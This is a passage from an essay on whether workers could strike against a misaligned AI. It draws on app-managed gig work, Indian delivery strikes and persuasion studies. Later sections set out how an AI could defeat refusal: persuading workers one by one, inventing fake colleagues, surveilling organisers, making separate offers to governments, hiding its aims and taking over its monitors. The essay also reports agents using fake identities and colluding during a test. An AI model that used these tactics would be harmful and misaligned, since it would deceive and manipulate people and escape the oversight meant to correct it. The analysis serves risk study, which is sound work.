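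They argue that job losses are harder to explain away. Job losses affect people who take no interest in AI safety, and unions already have the members and international contacts that safety organisations lack. But the losses would have to come quickly, because if automation is gradual, people find other work or blame themselves for failing to retrain, and governments can placate opponents with small concessions. They therefore suggest that campaigners might, for a time, have to support faster automation and oppose policies that soften its effects, such as a basic income.

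They admit that this is ethically dubious, but think it is better than exploiting accidents because society generally lets firms replace workers with machines. They also accept that mass unemployment could help authoritarian parties, raise international tension and leave more skilled people willing to misuse AI. Workers are unlikely to trust people who helped put them out of work, so one part of the safety movement would have to speed up automation while another organised against it. This arrangement might fail once the public learned of it.

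Another objection is that dangerous AI could arrive before the job losses. Sterri and Skjelbred reply that developers need to sell products to keep their investors, so widespread automation should come first. This reply is weaker if companies use their best systems internally to speed up research before selling them.

A larger problem is that the proposal relies on workers being angry about losing their jobs, but losing their jobs also takes away their leverage. A power engineer who has been replaced can no longer strike. She can still vote, march and campaign, which may be enough to influence an elected government that can enforce a ban, but would achieve much less against an AI that already held power and didn't need her. The best time for a labor movement to act would be when workers expect to lose their jobs but still have them, and Sterri and Skjelbred allow that expectations alone might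 be enough to mobilise people.

### Nowhere else to go

East Germans had an unusually good place to go. West Germany gave them citizenship at once, they spoke the language, and many had relatives there. OpenAI's employees could go to work for Microsoft. Both groups could leave the authority they objected to and still earn a living.

That would be much harder if every employer a worker could turn to relied on the same AI. If 1,000 technicians quit a data centre in protest and 900 of them take jobs at other sites that serve the same system, the AI loses only 100 workers. The AI may even benefit if the resignations split up a crew that was close to stopping work together. To deprive the AI of their labor, the technicians would have to leave its whole supply chain, and for many of them that would mean giving up the trade that made them valuable.

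Suppliers have the same problem. A cooling equipment maker could refuse to sell to one AI company, but that achieves little if its other customers run the same model or resell the equipment. Having several AI companies to choose from helps only if their systems are independent enough that one would gain nothing from labor withdrawn from another.

Preventing people from leaving would at least keep the most capable together, and Hirschman's theory gives some reason to expect more protest from them. East Germany is a reason not to rely on this, because the Wall had stood for 28 years before the crowds in Leipzig grew, and by then people had started to find a way around it. Workers with no other employer to go to could still strike, but they would have to buy food and communicate through businesses that depended on the AI they were refusing to serve.

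## Strikes by workers managed through apps

Delivery and ride-hailing companies use software to assign work, set pay and limit what workers can learn about one another. Their workers strike often, and these strikes are the closest existing test of how people coordinate against software that manages them. People own and run the companies, so the comparison with a misaligned AI is imperfect, but the software already does several things that such an AI would need to do to keep people working.

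### How an app manages a driver

A ride-hailing app offers a driver one trip at a time and gives her a few seconds to accept. If she declines, it offers the trip to another driver nearby, and she doesn't find out who took it or for how much. Passengers rate her after each trip. The company can close her account if her rating falls too low or its systems flag her for fraud, and she may never speak to anyone responsible for the decision.

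*On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (Dubal, 2023) describes three parts of driver pay that Uber has used in California. The base fare once depended on time and distance, but in 2022 Uber replaced that formula with an upfront price that drivers can't work out. A "surge" adds to the fare when an area is short of drivers. A "quest" is a bonus for completing a set number of trips, such as $50 to $200 for 100 trips in a week. Drivers in the same area can see different surges. Uber offers quests to only some drivers, and the bonus varies between them.

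Sekharan, Kasliwal and colleagues (2026), in *Forced Volatility*, studied Delhi riders for Blinkit, which delivers groceries within minutes. Blinkit changes its pay rates several times a day based on the weather, order sizes and the number of available riders. Software makes most of these changes, but managers step in during heavy rain or strikes. In 23 weekly pay records, bonuses made up about a quarter of earnings on average. Blinkit's app shows riders only their past six months of pay, without the amount for each order. Its competitors Instamart and BigBasket show only one month and two weeks. A rider who suspects a pay cut therefore has little evidence to show her colleagues.

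### Different pay for the same job

Dubal uses "algorithmic wage discrimination" to mean paying people different hourly wages for broadly similar work, using changing formulas and detailed data about each worker's location and behaviour. The term also covers how the software assigns trips, because drivers earn nothing while they wait for one. In 2023, according to the radio station WFDD (2023), two brothers who drove for Uber opened their apps in the same room and saw nearly identical trips, but Uber offered one of them slightly more. They could only guess why, and they would not have noticed the difference if they had been in separate cars.

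Dubal spent more than eight years among Uber and Lyft drivers, mostly around San Francisco, and thinks these differences may make it harder for drivers to organise. If a factory cuts everyone's wages by 10%, each worker knows the others have the same grievance. A driver whose offers get worse can't tell whether this is happening to anyone else, and she may blame herself. Adil, a Syrian refugee who slept in his car between shifts, kept driving partly because his friends seemed to earn more and he hoped to work out how. A Californian drivers' group helped calculate that its members earned $6.20 an hour after expenses and lost benefits. When its organisers met 65 drivers to discuss the figure, nobody believed it until they had gone through the numbers together.

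But most of Dubal's evidence comes from drivers who had already joined a group, and unequal pay was one of the things they were angry about. Individualized pay gives workers a grievance as well as dividing them. Without a comparison with similar drivers on uniform pay, it's hard to know which effect is larger.

The best measurements come from Britain, where drivers have a legal right to copies of the data companies hold about them. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) used data obtained through this right to analyse 1.5 million trips by 258 Uber drivers. Before 2023, Uber advertised that it took 25% of each fare. It then began to set the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately for each trip, and stopped showing drivers what the passenger had paid. Uber's chief executive told investors that the aim was "offering the right trip at the right price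 to the right driver".

Among 114 drivers with records for the year before and the year after the new pricing began, 93 earned less per hour under it and 21 earned more. The two groups had earned similar amounts before the change, and neither their hours nor their experience explained why their pay then diverged. Binns and colleagues don't claim that the new pricing caused the fall in pay, because passenger demand and the number of drivers changed too.

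The change also made drivers' experience less useful for a while. Binns and colleagues trained statistical models on one year's trips to predict the next year's pay. This usually worked well, but a model trained on 2022 did worse on 2023 than guessing the average every time. A model trained on 2023 predicted 2024 well, so drivers could probably have relearned the pattern, though they would have to start over if Uber changed the system again. People who can't work out their own pay will struggle to agree on what to demand.

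### Logging off together and turning work down

In 2019 Uber and Lyft drivers at Reagan National Airport, near Washington, drove up fares by switching off their apps together for a minute or two, several times a night. The software registered a shortage of drivers and raised the fare, and the drivers switched their apps back on once the fare was high enough.

This was about as easy as collective action gets, because the drivers were waiting in the same place, so they could see who was taking part, and they lost only a few minutes if an attempt failed. But the trick works only if a driver's pay rises with the passenger's fare. Under the system that Uber introduced in Britain in 2023, drivers who logged off together might push up the fare without earning any more.

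Turning down bad offers is harder to coordinate. Also in 2019, two American couriers for the delivery company DoorDash started #DeclineNow, a campaign urging couriers to reject any order that paid less than $7. Its Facebook group grew to tens of thousands of members, but DoorDash had more than a million couriers. When a member rejected an order for $4, the software could offer it to someone who had never heard of the campaign. If the company raised the price after several refusals, the higher pay went to whoever happened to get the next offer.

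British drivers described the same difficulty to Binns and colleagues. Uber had recruited so many drivers that people were reluctant to refuse a poorly paid trip, because they expected someone else to take it. Some also suspected that the software penalized refusals. One driver said that if he rejected two trips and then heard nothing, he would wonder whether the software was ignoring him and accept the next trip even if it didn't suit him. Drivers whose pay had held up under the new system tended to accept more trips, though the difference was small and has other possible explanations. Drivers can't check whether the suspicion is correct, and it is enough to discourage refusals even if it's wrong.

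### New Year's Eve in India

Indian delivery riders held two national strikes in the last week of 2025. The first was on 25 December. According to LexisNexis' *Gig workers’ nationwide strike*, the Indian Federation of App-Based Transport Workers claimed that nearly 40,000 riders joined it and that it disrupted 50 to 60% of services in many cities. The platforms said operations stabilised later that day.

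The second strike was on New Year's Eve, one of the busiest evenings of the year. Two unions said beforehand that more than 170,000 workers had confirmed they would take part (NDTV's *Gig Workers' Strike Call Fails To Chill New Year's Eve Delivery Rush*). Afterwards the unions estimated that over 200,000 had logged off between 7 am and midnight (The News Minute's *Over two lakh gig workers log off nationwide*). Another union and its allies claimed that over 100,000 workers in 22 cities had gone on strike (The Quint).

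The companies reported a record day. Deepinder Goyal, founder of the food delivery company Zomato, said that Zomato and its sister company Blinkit had delivered more than 7.5 million orders to over 6.3 million customers, according to Inc42's *Delivery Platforms Log Record Festive Orders Despite Gig Workers’ Strike*. He also said that more than 450,000 riders were active, Oneindia reported. The unions disputed the record, and no one has independently checked either side's figures.

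Both could be roughly right, because the strikers also included people who worked for Swiggy, Amazon and other companies. If we generously assume that 200,000 people who would have worked for Zomato or Blinkit stayed away, and that the strike didn't change the number of orders, the remaining 450,000 riders delivered about 16.7 orders each. That is roughly 45% more than the 11.5 each that 650,000 riders would have delivered without the strike. A strike by nearly a third of the workforce would then mainly have given the others more work and more pay that evening. This is the temptation Olson described, and it would have existed even without a bonus.

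Companies also offered bonuses. The Free Press Journal's *Zomato & Swiggy Boost Incentives* (2025) reported offers of up to 150 rupees per order, about three times the average of 48 rupees that Sekharan and colleagues found for 41 Blinkit orders that year. It also reported payouts of 3,000 to 10,000 rupees a day, but the upper figure appears to cover two days. IANS's *Swiggy, Zomato hike delivery incentives amid nationwide gig workers’ strike call* says that Swiggy offered up to 10,000 rupees (about $110) across 31 December and 1 January, including up to 2,000 for working from 6 pm to midnight on New Year's Eve. Another company, Zepto, also raised its bonuses. IANS also reports a temporary waiver of penalties for refusing or cancelling orders.

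Goyal said his companies had broken the record without additional incentives. He may have meant that they paid no more than on any other New Year's Eve, since people familiar with the matter told NDTV that higher payouts were standard on such days. So it isn't clear how much of the extra pay was a response to the strike. The company's reason for offering it made no difference to a rider deciding whether to log off.

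### What a bonus does to a strike

A bonus that riders can earn only while logged in is a selective incentive to keep working. It is unusually reliable because Swiggy would still exist after a successful strike and could pay what it owed. The bonus therefore works like the one paid in advance in the earlier example, which left the worker no reason to strike even if she was sure her colleagues would.

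Bonuses for reaching a target also make stopping more expensive as a worker gets closer to it. In Dubal's *The House Always Wins*, an Uber driver called Domingo was one trip away from a $100 bonus for completing 96 trips. Logging off then would have cost him the $100 as well as the fare for that trip. Striking on Monday morning, when he was further from the target, would have cost him much less. Drivers on different targets get close to their bonuses at different times, so no single time to strike suits them all.

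The targets can also be too hard to meet. A rider quoted in *'Impossible targets'* was offered 2,175 rupees for completing 19 orders in six hours on New Year's Eve. He expected to fall short because restaurants were too busy to prepare online orders quickly. A company can therefore keep people working by offering bonuses it may not have to pay.

Tailoring bonuses to each rider would make this even cheaper. Suppose a company needs 600 of its 1,000 riders during a strike, and the smallest bonuses they would accept are spread evenly between 0 and 1,000 rupees. If the company offers everyone the same bonus, it has to offer 600 rupees and spends 360,000. If it knows what each rider would accept, it can pay the 600 who would accept the least an average of 300 rupees and spend 180,000. Press reports from New Year's Eve don't describe tailored offers, and a real company would have to guess what each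 worker would accept. But Uber and Blinkit already collect the kind of data that would help them guess.

Pay can also fall again after a strike. Many Blinkit riders in Green Park, one of the Delhi areas studied, told Sekharan and colleagues that managers raised pay for a few days after a strike and then cut it below the level that had caused the strike. This testimony comes from a small project, but it fits what the software allows. While a factory has to announce a cut to reverse a wage deal, a delivery company can adjust bonuses every few hours, so riders may need weeks to be sure they have lost what they won.

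The Indian strikes got politicians' attention. In January 2026, after India's labour minister met the delivery companies, Blinkit dropped its promise of delivery within ten minutes, which the unions had wanted the government to ban. The promise was public, so anyone could see whether Blinkit had dropped it. It is much harder to check whether a company has kept its word about a bonus formula that keeps changing.

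### Organisers and meeting places

The rider who expected to miss his target also said that strikers risked having their accounts blocked. A company can easily do this without formally dismissing anyone, and other riders may not notice that a colleague has gone. If they do notice, they can't easily tell whether he lost his account for organising, for a low rating or by mistake. Unions also accused the companies of using the police against the New Year's Eve strike, while Goyal thanked the local authorities for their support.

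The Chinese authorities went much further with Chen Guojiang, a courier in Beijing. He ran chat groups with more than 14,000 members on the messaging service WeChat, where couriers got advice about accidents and pay disputes. In February 2021 he publicly criticised Ele.me, one of China's two largest delivery companies, over a Lunar New Year bonus. The company had promised couriers extra money for working through the holiday, then made the later targets much harder to reach. Ele.me apologised, but police detained Chen later that month. The authorities accused him of "picking quarrels and provoking trouble", an offence that can carry five years in prison, and held him until around the end of the year. His groups had reached thousands of people who had never met, but they depended heavily on one man whom the police could easily find.

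Workers who meet in person have other ways to organise. In London in 2016, the food delivery company Deliveroo needed couriers to be near restaurants, so it used its app to send them to set places to wait for orders, where they got to know one another. When the company tried to replace hourly pay with a fee for each delivery, the couriers used WhatsApp groups to organise a strike that lasted several days. Deliveroo then said it would not force them to accept the new terms.

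Blinkit's warehouses bring riders together too, but high turnover makes it hard to keep a joint effort going. Sekharan and colleagues worked with a Delhi union on a chatbot to which riders could send screenshots of their pay. The union could have used these to show how pay changed over time, including after a strike. The researchers wanted 10 to 12 regular contributors at each of five warehouses, but few riders kept sending their records, even with daily reminders. Some left the chat groups, and the researchers met new people on every visit. Riders were more interested in talking about minimum wages and collective action than about data, and many would be gone before a shared record became useful.

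### What European law requires

The European Union's 2024 Platform Work Directive addresses some of these obstacles. It requires companies to give workers a way to contact one another and their representatives privately and securely, either through the app or by equally effective means. Companies must not read or monitor these conversations. Their automated systems must not use personal data to predict whether someone will exercise basic rights, such as taking collective action, or to infer union membership. A person must make any decision to suspend or close an account, and the worker has a right to an explanation.

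These rules would have made it harder for companies to treat a European organiser the way they can treat riders elsewhere. But if the private channel runs through the company's own app, workers have to trust that nobody is reading it. Outsiders may also find it hard to prove that a system predicts strikes, because software that predicts staff shortages might do much the same thing without being labelled as strike prediction.

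The directive requires companies to tell workers how automated systems affect their pay, but it doesn't require equal pay for similar trips. *The Algorithmic-Human Manager* (2026), a study of Indian gig work, recommends more transparency, including a full breakdown of the formula for every payment and a log in the app of each rule change. Dubal doubts that transparency is enough and proposes a ban on individually varied pay, which workers could not waive. The ban would probably help organisers more, since workers with a shared pay rate could compare and defend the same terms.

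Member states have until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law (Ius Laboris, *EU Platform Work Directive*, 2026). Szabová's *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive* (August 2026) described progress across the EU as slow. The Czech government had published a draft but expected its main provisions to take effect on 1 January 2027, a month late. Germany was still drafting its law in May, according to DLA Piper's *Germany moves forward on transposing the Platform Work Directive (update)* (2026). Until national law includes the directive, couriers generally can't enforce it against a private company.

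### AI agents that hire people

On a few websites, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) can hire people directly. The best known is RentAHuman, which launched in February 2026 for physical tasks that software can't do. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) reports that the site claimed 539,000 registered workers on 20 February but had only 303 active listings that day, or about one for every 1,800 workers. Each listing could hire several people, so the number of workers per opening was somewhat lower. A reporter who looked for work there for two days earned nothing, according to Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026).

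Later evidence also points to limited use. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, examined every listing that searches of the site and a smaller competitor returned on 31 May. After removing advertisements and other irrelevant posts, 779 tasks remained, and requesters had already cancelled 404 of them. Only 72 were labeled as posted by an agent or bot, compared with 676 labeled as posted by a human. The 72 came from just 20 account names, and nobody had verified the labels. The listings don't show how many people finished a task or got paid. The competitor had one listing, and a third site had none.

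Even so, the tasks give some idea of the work software needs people to do. Three-quarters of the listings with an agent or bot label required action in the physical world, compared with 45% of those with a human label. More than half required photographs as proof. An AI that can't visit a site could use such photographs to check that someone had replaced a part or delivered a package.

If even some of the sign-ups are real, they weaken the bargaining power of people doing simple tasks. Mohseni's model predicts that competing suppliers of the same service will undercut one another until they gain almost nothing, and hundreds of thousands of strangers competing for a few hundred errands is close to what the model assumes. Such a crowd could help an AI replace people who deliver packages or photograph buildings, but it would be much less help in replacing a striking grid operator, whose work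 takes years to learn.

### Managers, courts and competitors

Workers managed through today's apps can appeal to people outside the app. In 2021 Britain's Supreme Court upheld a ruling that Uber's drivers were workers with a right to the minimum wage, and that their working time included waiting with the app on. Binns and colleagues report that Uber complied only in part and still pays nothing for waiting. In 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam ruled against Uber in a case brought by drivers who had lost their accounts through largely automated decisions. These cases took years, but the company had offices, assets and managers that a court could reach.

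An AI agent has no legal identity. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) points out that a contract with one must belong to someone else, such as its developer, the company that owns the account or the website. A worker can pursue that person or company if it still controls the agent. If a misaligned AI had escaped its owner's control, a judgment against the owner might not change what the AI did.

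Competition protects workers too. If Zomato blocks a rider, the rider can apply to Swiggy, and on New Year's Eve both companies needed riders, which helped push up pay. Riders would lose that alternative if one AI ran both services. The companies also had limited reason to try to win, because a strike threatened only one evening's business. An AI that expected a strike to end in its shutdown would have reason to spend far more than 150 rupees an order to keep people at work.

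## How an AI could block a coordinated refusal, and what would limit it

An AI that wanted to keep people at work could mostly use methods that governments and employers have already used, such as paying people to stay, printing misleading news, cutting telephone lines, arresting organisers and bringing in substitutes. But those governments and employers needed other people to carry out these methods, such as the printers of the *British Gazette* and the Stasi's informers, any of whom could in principle have refused. A capable AI could do most of the desk work of repression itself, and it could give every worker the attention that a secret police force gives to a few hundred suspects. It would still need people or robots to use physical force, such as driving a tank through a shipyard gate.

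### Millions of conversations at once

An AI could try to talk workers out of a strike one at a time. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested how well current systems persuade people, using four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or a human persuader, usually for about 14 minutes, and then rated the policy again. The AI moved ratings about 13 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, moved ratings 8.3 points, even though they had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours. In a later experiment, professional canvassers moved ratings 6.9 points.

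The AI's advantage seems to have come from speed rather than special insight into the listener. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited it to human length and pace, it did no better than debaters with extra coaching. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up.

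The last experiment tested behaviour by giving people a £1 bonus and letting them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and professional fundraisers raised it by about 7. Giving away part of a pound is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a month's wages, but an AI trying to prevent a strike would have the easier task of persuading people to keep working.

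When Hackenburg and colleagues went back to the same people months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to an undetectable 0.4. One conversation probably wouldn't make anyone loyal to an AI for long. But an AI trying to stop a strike planned for Monday only needs the effect to last until then. If the worker who needs to be two-thirds sure that enough others will join is 75% sure on Sunday, and an AI lowers that by 13 points, she is 62% sure on Monday and goes to work.

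Those 13 points come from opinions about policy, and she knows her colleagues much better than most people know British policy. The AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among people who already knew more about the issue. The participants were also paid volunteers talking to strangers, and few people would otherwise give a persuader 14 minutes of their time. But an AI that directed workers through earpieces could talk to them all day. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, Shulman, who researches risks from AI, says he thinks propaganda might decide the outcome, but that people resist persuasion a good deal and no message is sure to work.

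### Colleagues who don't exist

An AI could also discourage a strike by inventing colleagues. Suppose 60 of the 70 technicians in a group chat are willing to strike, and one of them will go ahead if at least two-thirds of the group will. Since 86% are willing, she would strike. But if the AI adds 30 fake members who all say they are staying at work, she sees that only 60 of 100 are willing and stays too, even though her opinion of the AI and the other technicians' willingness to strike haven't changed.

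In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that an AI agent had used fake identities to pressure a software maintainer. Maintainers look after shared code and often deal with contributors they have never met, so they are among the easiest people to deceive this way. A repair crew who have worked together in person for ten years would be much harder to fool, at least about one another.

In Edmond's model, having many sources of information protects citizens unless a regime can easily distort them all. A government that wanted to run a thousand accounts posing as trade unionists would have to pay people to write the messages, whereas an AI could write them itself.

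Once workers knew that fakes were common, they would also have less reason to believe the AI's reports that everyone was back at work. But general distrust helps whichever side wants no change, because workers who doubt every message will tend to keep doing what they did the day before. They could avoid relying on such messages by meeting in person and sending someone they know to the next plant, as the Gdańsk strikers did with their couriers. That works between neighbouring shipyards, but it would be very slow between a chip factory in Taiwan and a quartz mine on another continent.

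### Finding the people who would go first

The best evidence on AI surveillance and unrest comes from China. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, studied local police forces that bought facial-recognition software. They found that unrest in an area led its police to buy more software in the next quarter. This made it hard to tell whether the software worked, since the places with the most software also had the most unrest.

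They avoided this problem by using the weather, which affects how likely people are to protest regardless of what the police have bought. Weather that normally increased unrest had a smaller effect where the police had already bought more facial-recognition software. Purchases by other parts of the government made no such difference. This suggests that police surveillance reduced unrest, rather than some other feature of the places that could afford the software. Police forces that bought more also hired fewer staff afterwards and shifted towards skilled desk jobs. According to the consent theory of power, replacing officers with software leaves fewer people who might refuse an order.

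Beraja and colleagues don't claim that China owes its political stability mainly to AI. They also measured unrest in general, and strikes differ because an employer can tell who is on strike by who is absent, without a camera. Organisers need to hide the conversations in which they plan the strike. Shulman points out that billions of smartphones already carry enough cameras and microphones to monitor everyone, and that an AI could supply the labor that Poland's secret police lacked to go through the recordings.

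An AI might not have to punish many people to stop tens of millions of workers in dozens of countries from refusing to work. It could not punish them all, because it needs them at work. But in Granovetter's crowd of 100, transferring the one person willing to go first keeps the other 99 at work. If one in a thousand of ten million workers would go first, the AI has to deal with 10,000 people, about a ninth of the number the Stasi employed.

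The AI would first have to identify the potential leaders, though. Suppose its software correctly flags 90% of these 10,000 people and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else. Its list would then contain 9,000 potential leaders and 99,900 harmless workers. Transferring them all would disrupt the work the AI was trying to protect, and many of them would start asking each other why they had been moved. So the software would have to be very accurate, or the AI would have to wait until people began to organise, when it would have more evidence but less time to act.

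### Reasons to avoid open force

The AI would also run a risk by using open force. According to a post on the blog Cold Takes, people who realised AIs were trying to defeat them could attack or shut down the few places that house most of the servers. The AI therefore has good reason not to have miners shot. Open violence would make clear to millions of workers, on the same day, what the AI was. German workers learned of a threat in this way in 1920, when they saw soldiers occupy the ministries.

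This limits the AI while it still depends on people, but it leaves other ways to block a refusal. Bonuses, transfers and suspended accounts look like ordinary management. Human authorities might also coerce the strikers themselves, sincerely believing they were protecting the electricity supply. An AI advising a government on maintaining the power supply could recommend mass dismissals like Reagan's, and the strikers would seem more dangerous than the AI.

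Cold Takes adds that the AIs could keep the threat ambiguous. People might see that some AI systems were gathering resources and behaving unethically without learning how far the plan went, while the AIs built up enough allies and destructive power that attacking them would look reckless. The incentive to hide therefore weakens as the AIs become more able to survive discovery.

### Working slowly

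Workers who can't organise a strike can still work slowly, pretend to forget tasks and leave faults unreported. An AI would probably find this the hardest form of refusal to stop. It requires no meetings or strike fund, workers keep their wages, and each can start alone without being confident that others will join. It would also be hard to prove in jobs that rely on tacit knowledge, since only the technician knows how long it should take to get an unreliable machine running again.

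A work slowdown would mostly delay the AI. If half the workforce works at 80% of its usual speed, output falls by 10%, which overtime might make up. If everyone slows down that much, a programme of mines and robot factories that would have made the AI self-sufficient in 10 years takes 12 and a half. The extra two and a half years could be very valuable if a government used them.

Deliberately slow or careless work has to stay hidden, so it can't prompt others to join as a walkout can, and workers can't use it to back up demands. An AI watching through workers' cameras could also look for it by comparing each repair with thousands of others, which no foreman could do. Some of the workers with the most leverage would hesitate to be careless, because a technician who leaves a fault in a power station may hurt her colleagues or cut off power to a hospital.

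### A different offer for each group

To assess whether people could coordinate against an AI, Shulman first considers countries. If the United States and its allies were ahead in AI, he says, a misaligned AI could approach governments that had fallen behind or that the rest of the world shunned, and offer them technology in return for workers and places to build robots and data centres. Because each side would have trouble trusting the other, the AI could hand over something useful straight away. It could also tell each government that another would accept if it refused.

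Patel doubts that any government would be stupid enough to help an AI build a robot army. Shulman replies that there would be plenty of arguments for doing so, and that the AI could combine offers with threats against whole countries or individual leaders. He compares this to the Spanish conquest of Mexico, in which a small band of better-armed Spaniards became the core of an alliance of peoples who resented Aztec rule. These allies made up most of the army that overthrew the empire, and the Spanish gradually subjugated them too.

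An AI that needed technicians could take the same approach as the Spaniards, who needed those allies only until they had won. If power engineers in 20 countries refused to work, the AI could offer just one country cheap medicines and new power stations in exchange for its engineers returning to work. The other 19 groups would then be asking for more than the first had accepted. This is the undercutting that Mohseni's model predicts. The strikers in Gdańsk and Szczecin prevented it by promising each other not to settle separately, but they lived in the same country and opposed the same government.

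*Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (Park and Tegmark, 2023) models how such divisions weaken a movement. The paper is about people who oppose AI companies' plans to replace workers, but the mathematics also applies to people facing a misaligned AI. In the model, two sides fight a series of battles, and each side is divided into equal parts. A side's chance of winning a battle depends on the size of its part relative to the other side's. Each result moves the front line one place, and a side loses once the line has passed all its parts.

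Suppose the opponent is four times as strong as the movement in total but is split into ten parts. A united movement is stronger than any one of those parts and wins 71% of battles. If the movement splits into three, each piece is weaker than the part it faces and wins only 45%. The table gives the chances of winning the whole conflict, calculated with Park and Tegmark's formula.

| Groups in the movement | Chance of winning against ten separate parts | Chance of winning against one united opponent |
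|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 20% |
| 2 | 39% | 12% |
| 3 | 8% | 8% |

Unity helps in both columns, but much less in the right-hand column, where the opponent is also united. A single AI, or many copies with the same goal, would be more like that opponent. Workers would then need to weaken the AI as well as unite, for example by withholding something it can't get elsewhere.

In the second half of the model, members decide whether uniting is worth what they would have to give up. With the figures in the left-hand column, going from two groups to one raises the chance of winning by 21 percentage points. A member who discounts the future at 5% a year will unite if each year of victory is worth at least a quarter of what she gives up. If she discounts it at 100% a year, so that next year matters only about 37% as much as this one, each year of victory has to be worth eight times what she gives up.

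Park and Tegmark call the second kind of member myopic. Members also hold back when they underestimate the harm or expect to do well if the other side wins. Defeatists think the opponent is too strong for unity to make a difference, and complacent members think it is too weak for unity to be necessary. Since these opposite beliefs both discourage people from joining, an AI that could talk to everyone separately wouldn't need a consistent story. It could tell the power workers that it was harmless and the chip engineers that it was unstoppable.

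The model leaves out free-riding, one of the main obstacles to a strike. It assumes that any member can veto the alliance, so a member who won't contribute her share leaves no alliance to free-ride on. A real worker can keep working and hope that the others win without her. The evidence is also thin. Park and Tegmark's examples range from Napoleon's Italian campaign to an American anti-littering charity that packaging companies set up. They say the charity split environmentalists between cleaning up litter and cutting packaging. Division worked in all of these cases, so they can't show how often it fails.

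### Automating jobs during a strike

A strike gives the other side a reason to learn to manage without the strikers. If 45 workers walk out of the plant that has 100 and needs 60 to run, only 55 remain and the plant stops. If the AI can automate one job a week during the strike, the plant needs only 55 people after five weeks and restarts without any striker returning. The British railways, by contrast, still needed their strikers back in 1926.

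How realistic this is depends on the job. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. The company used its own models to produce these ratings, and people still supervise the work. But even if the true figure is half that, AI researchers are losing leverage quickly. In a few years, a mass threat to resign like the one at OpenAI in 2023 might only slow a company down.

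Those figures don't apply to someone who replaces electrical transformers. Automating her job takes robots, and building robots takes mines, factories and people to run them. If those people are also on strike, the AI can't quickly replace them or her. A strike that included the robot supply chain would therefore be far harder to break through automation than a strike of the same size that left it running. However, designing better robots is mostly desk work and could continue while the factories stood idle.

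Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023, while the studios still needed their labor. They stayed out for 146 days and won significant protections against AI. During the strike the actor Justine Bateman, whom Park and Tegmark quote, warned that the unions would not have this kind of leverage in three years. The studios were human employers who wanted to keep making films with writers, so the result is weak evidence about bargaining with an AI. But her argument about timing applies to any worker whose job is next to be automated.

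### Ordering a shutdown

A government might not need a strike, because it could order the data centres to close. That would take some officials and technicians with legal authority, rather than millions of volunteers who each have to guess whether the others will join. Shulman agrees that large data centres are easy to find and vulnerable in the early stages. He thinks the long chip supply chain is valuable mainly because it gives governments a chance to regulate AI before a crisis, and he expects it to help less afterwards.

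This is a strong argument for having the legal powers and the off switches ready, but a government might not use them. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, Thompson (2025) analyses an AI that can either trade with people or steal from them. It trades if it expects to be punished for stealing, and people will punish it only if doing so harms them less than putting up with the theft. If closing the data centres would do 20 units of damage to a country because its banks and hospitals depend on them, and the AI is doing 5 units of harm, the government will leave them open. An AI that understood this would take a little at a time, and each business that came to rely on it would make stopping it more damaging.

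Shulman adds that an AI with a weapon capable of killing most of a country's citizens could make its government hesitate even longer. One country's shutdown order also doesn't apply to data centres in another, including any whose government has accepted the AI's offer. Still, a shutdown order and a strike would support each other. Officials need electricians to carry out the order, and the electricians would be obeying the lawful government, as German civil servants could say they were in 1920.

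### Help from other AI systems

People organising a refusal could use AI too. A trustworthy system could translate between 20 groups of engineers, look for fake accounts and check reports that a plant was running. It could also answer a hostile AI's 37 claims as fast as they arrived, which human debaters could not do.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano expects AI systems to do most of the monitoring of other AI systems, and eventually much of law enforcement. In his talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he says good outcomes will also involve good AI keeping bad AI in check. He worries that companies may train many systems in similar ways, so that they go wrong together. Shulman's scenario starts after this has happened. When Patel asks whether AI could help countries make agreements they can verify, Shulman says it could in several ways, but that in his scenario every AI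 is already working against humans.

An attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, gives some idea of how readily AI agents work together. METR reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 OpenAI agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board during a test of their hacking abilities, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they mainly wanted to understand how the test would score them, so this wasn't a plot against humanity, but it makes it harder to assume that separate copies of an AI will stay separate. It is mildly encouraging that the other 500 or so didn't join, though that doesn't mean they warned anyone about the attack.

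Shulman points out that AIs conspiring against people would each have to keep turning down a large reward. People train AI systems by rewarding answers they rate highly, and they would rate evidence of a plot very highly. He thinks no human coup or revolution has faced so difficult a problem, and he puts the chance of a forcible AI takeover at only one in four or one in five. So workers might well find an AI they could rely on, but they would need a way to tell which one. An older system running on a union's own computers would be a safer choice than an assistant running on their opponent's.

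### Finding out that there is something to refuse

All of this assumes that people know the AI is misaligned. Shulman thinks the decisive moment may come when AI systems take control of the computers that are supposed to monitor them, and that nobody may notice. People would keep receiving good reports and would see no reason to refuse to work. They would build the data centres and robots because the AI seemed to be curing diseases and strengthening their armies.

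Christiano describes how training could produce this. As AI systems take on work that people don't fully understand, people will judge them more by results. Suppose an AI breaks a server and gets a low rating. It might learn not to break servers, or to make sure nobody finds out. Either would earn it better ratings in future, and he doesn't know which one training would teach. If the AI learned to hide what it did, a grid operator could work beside it for years and see only that the grid ran well.

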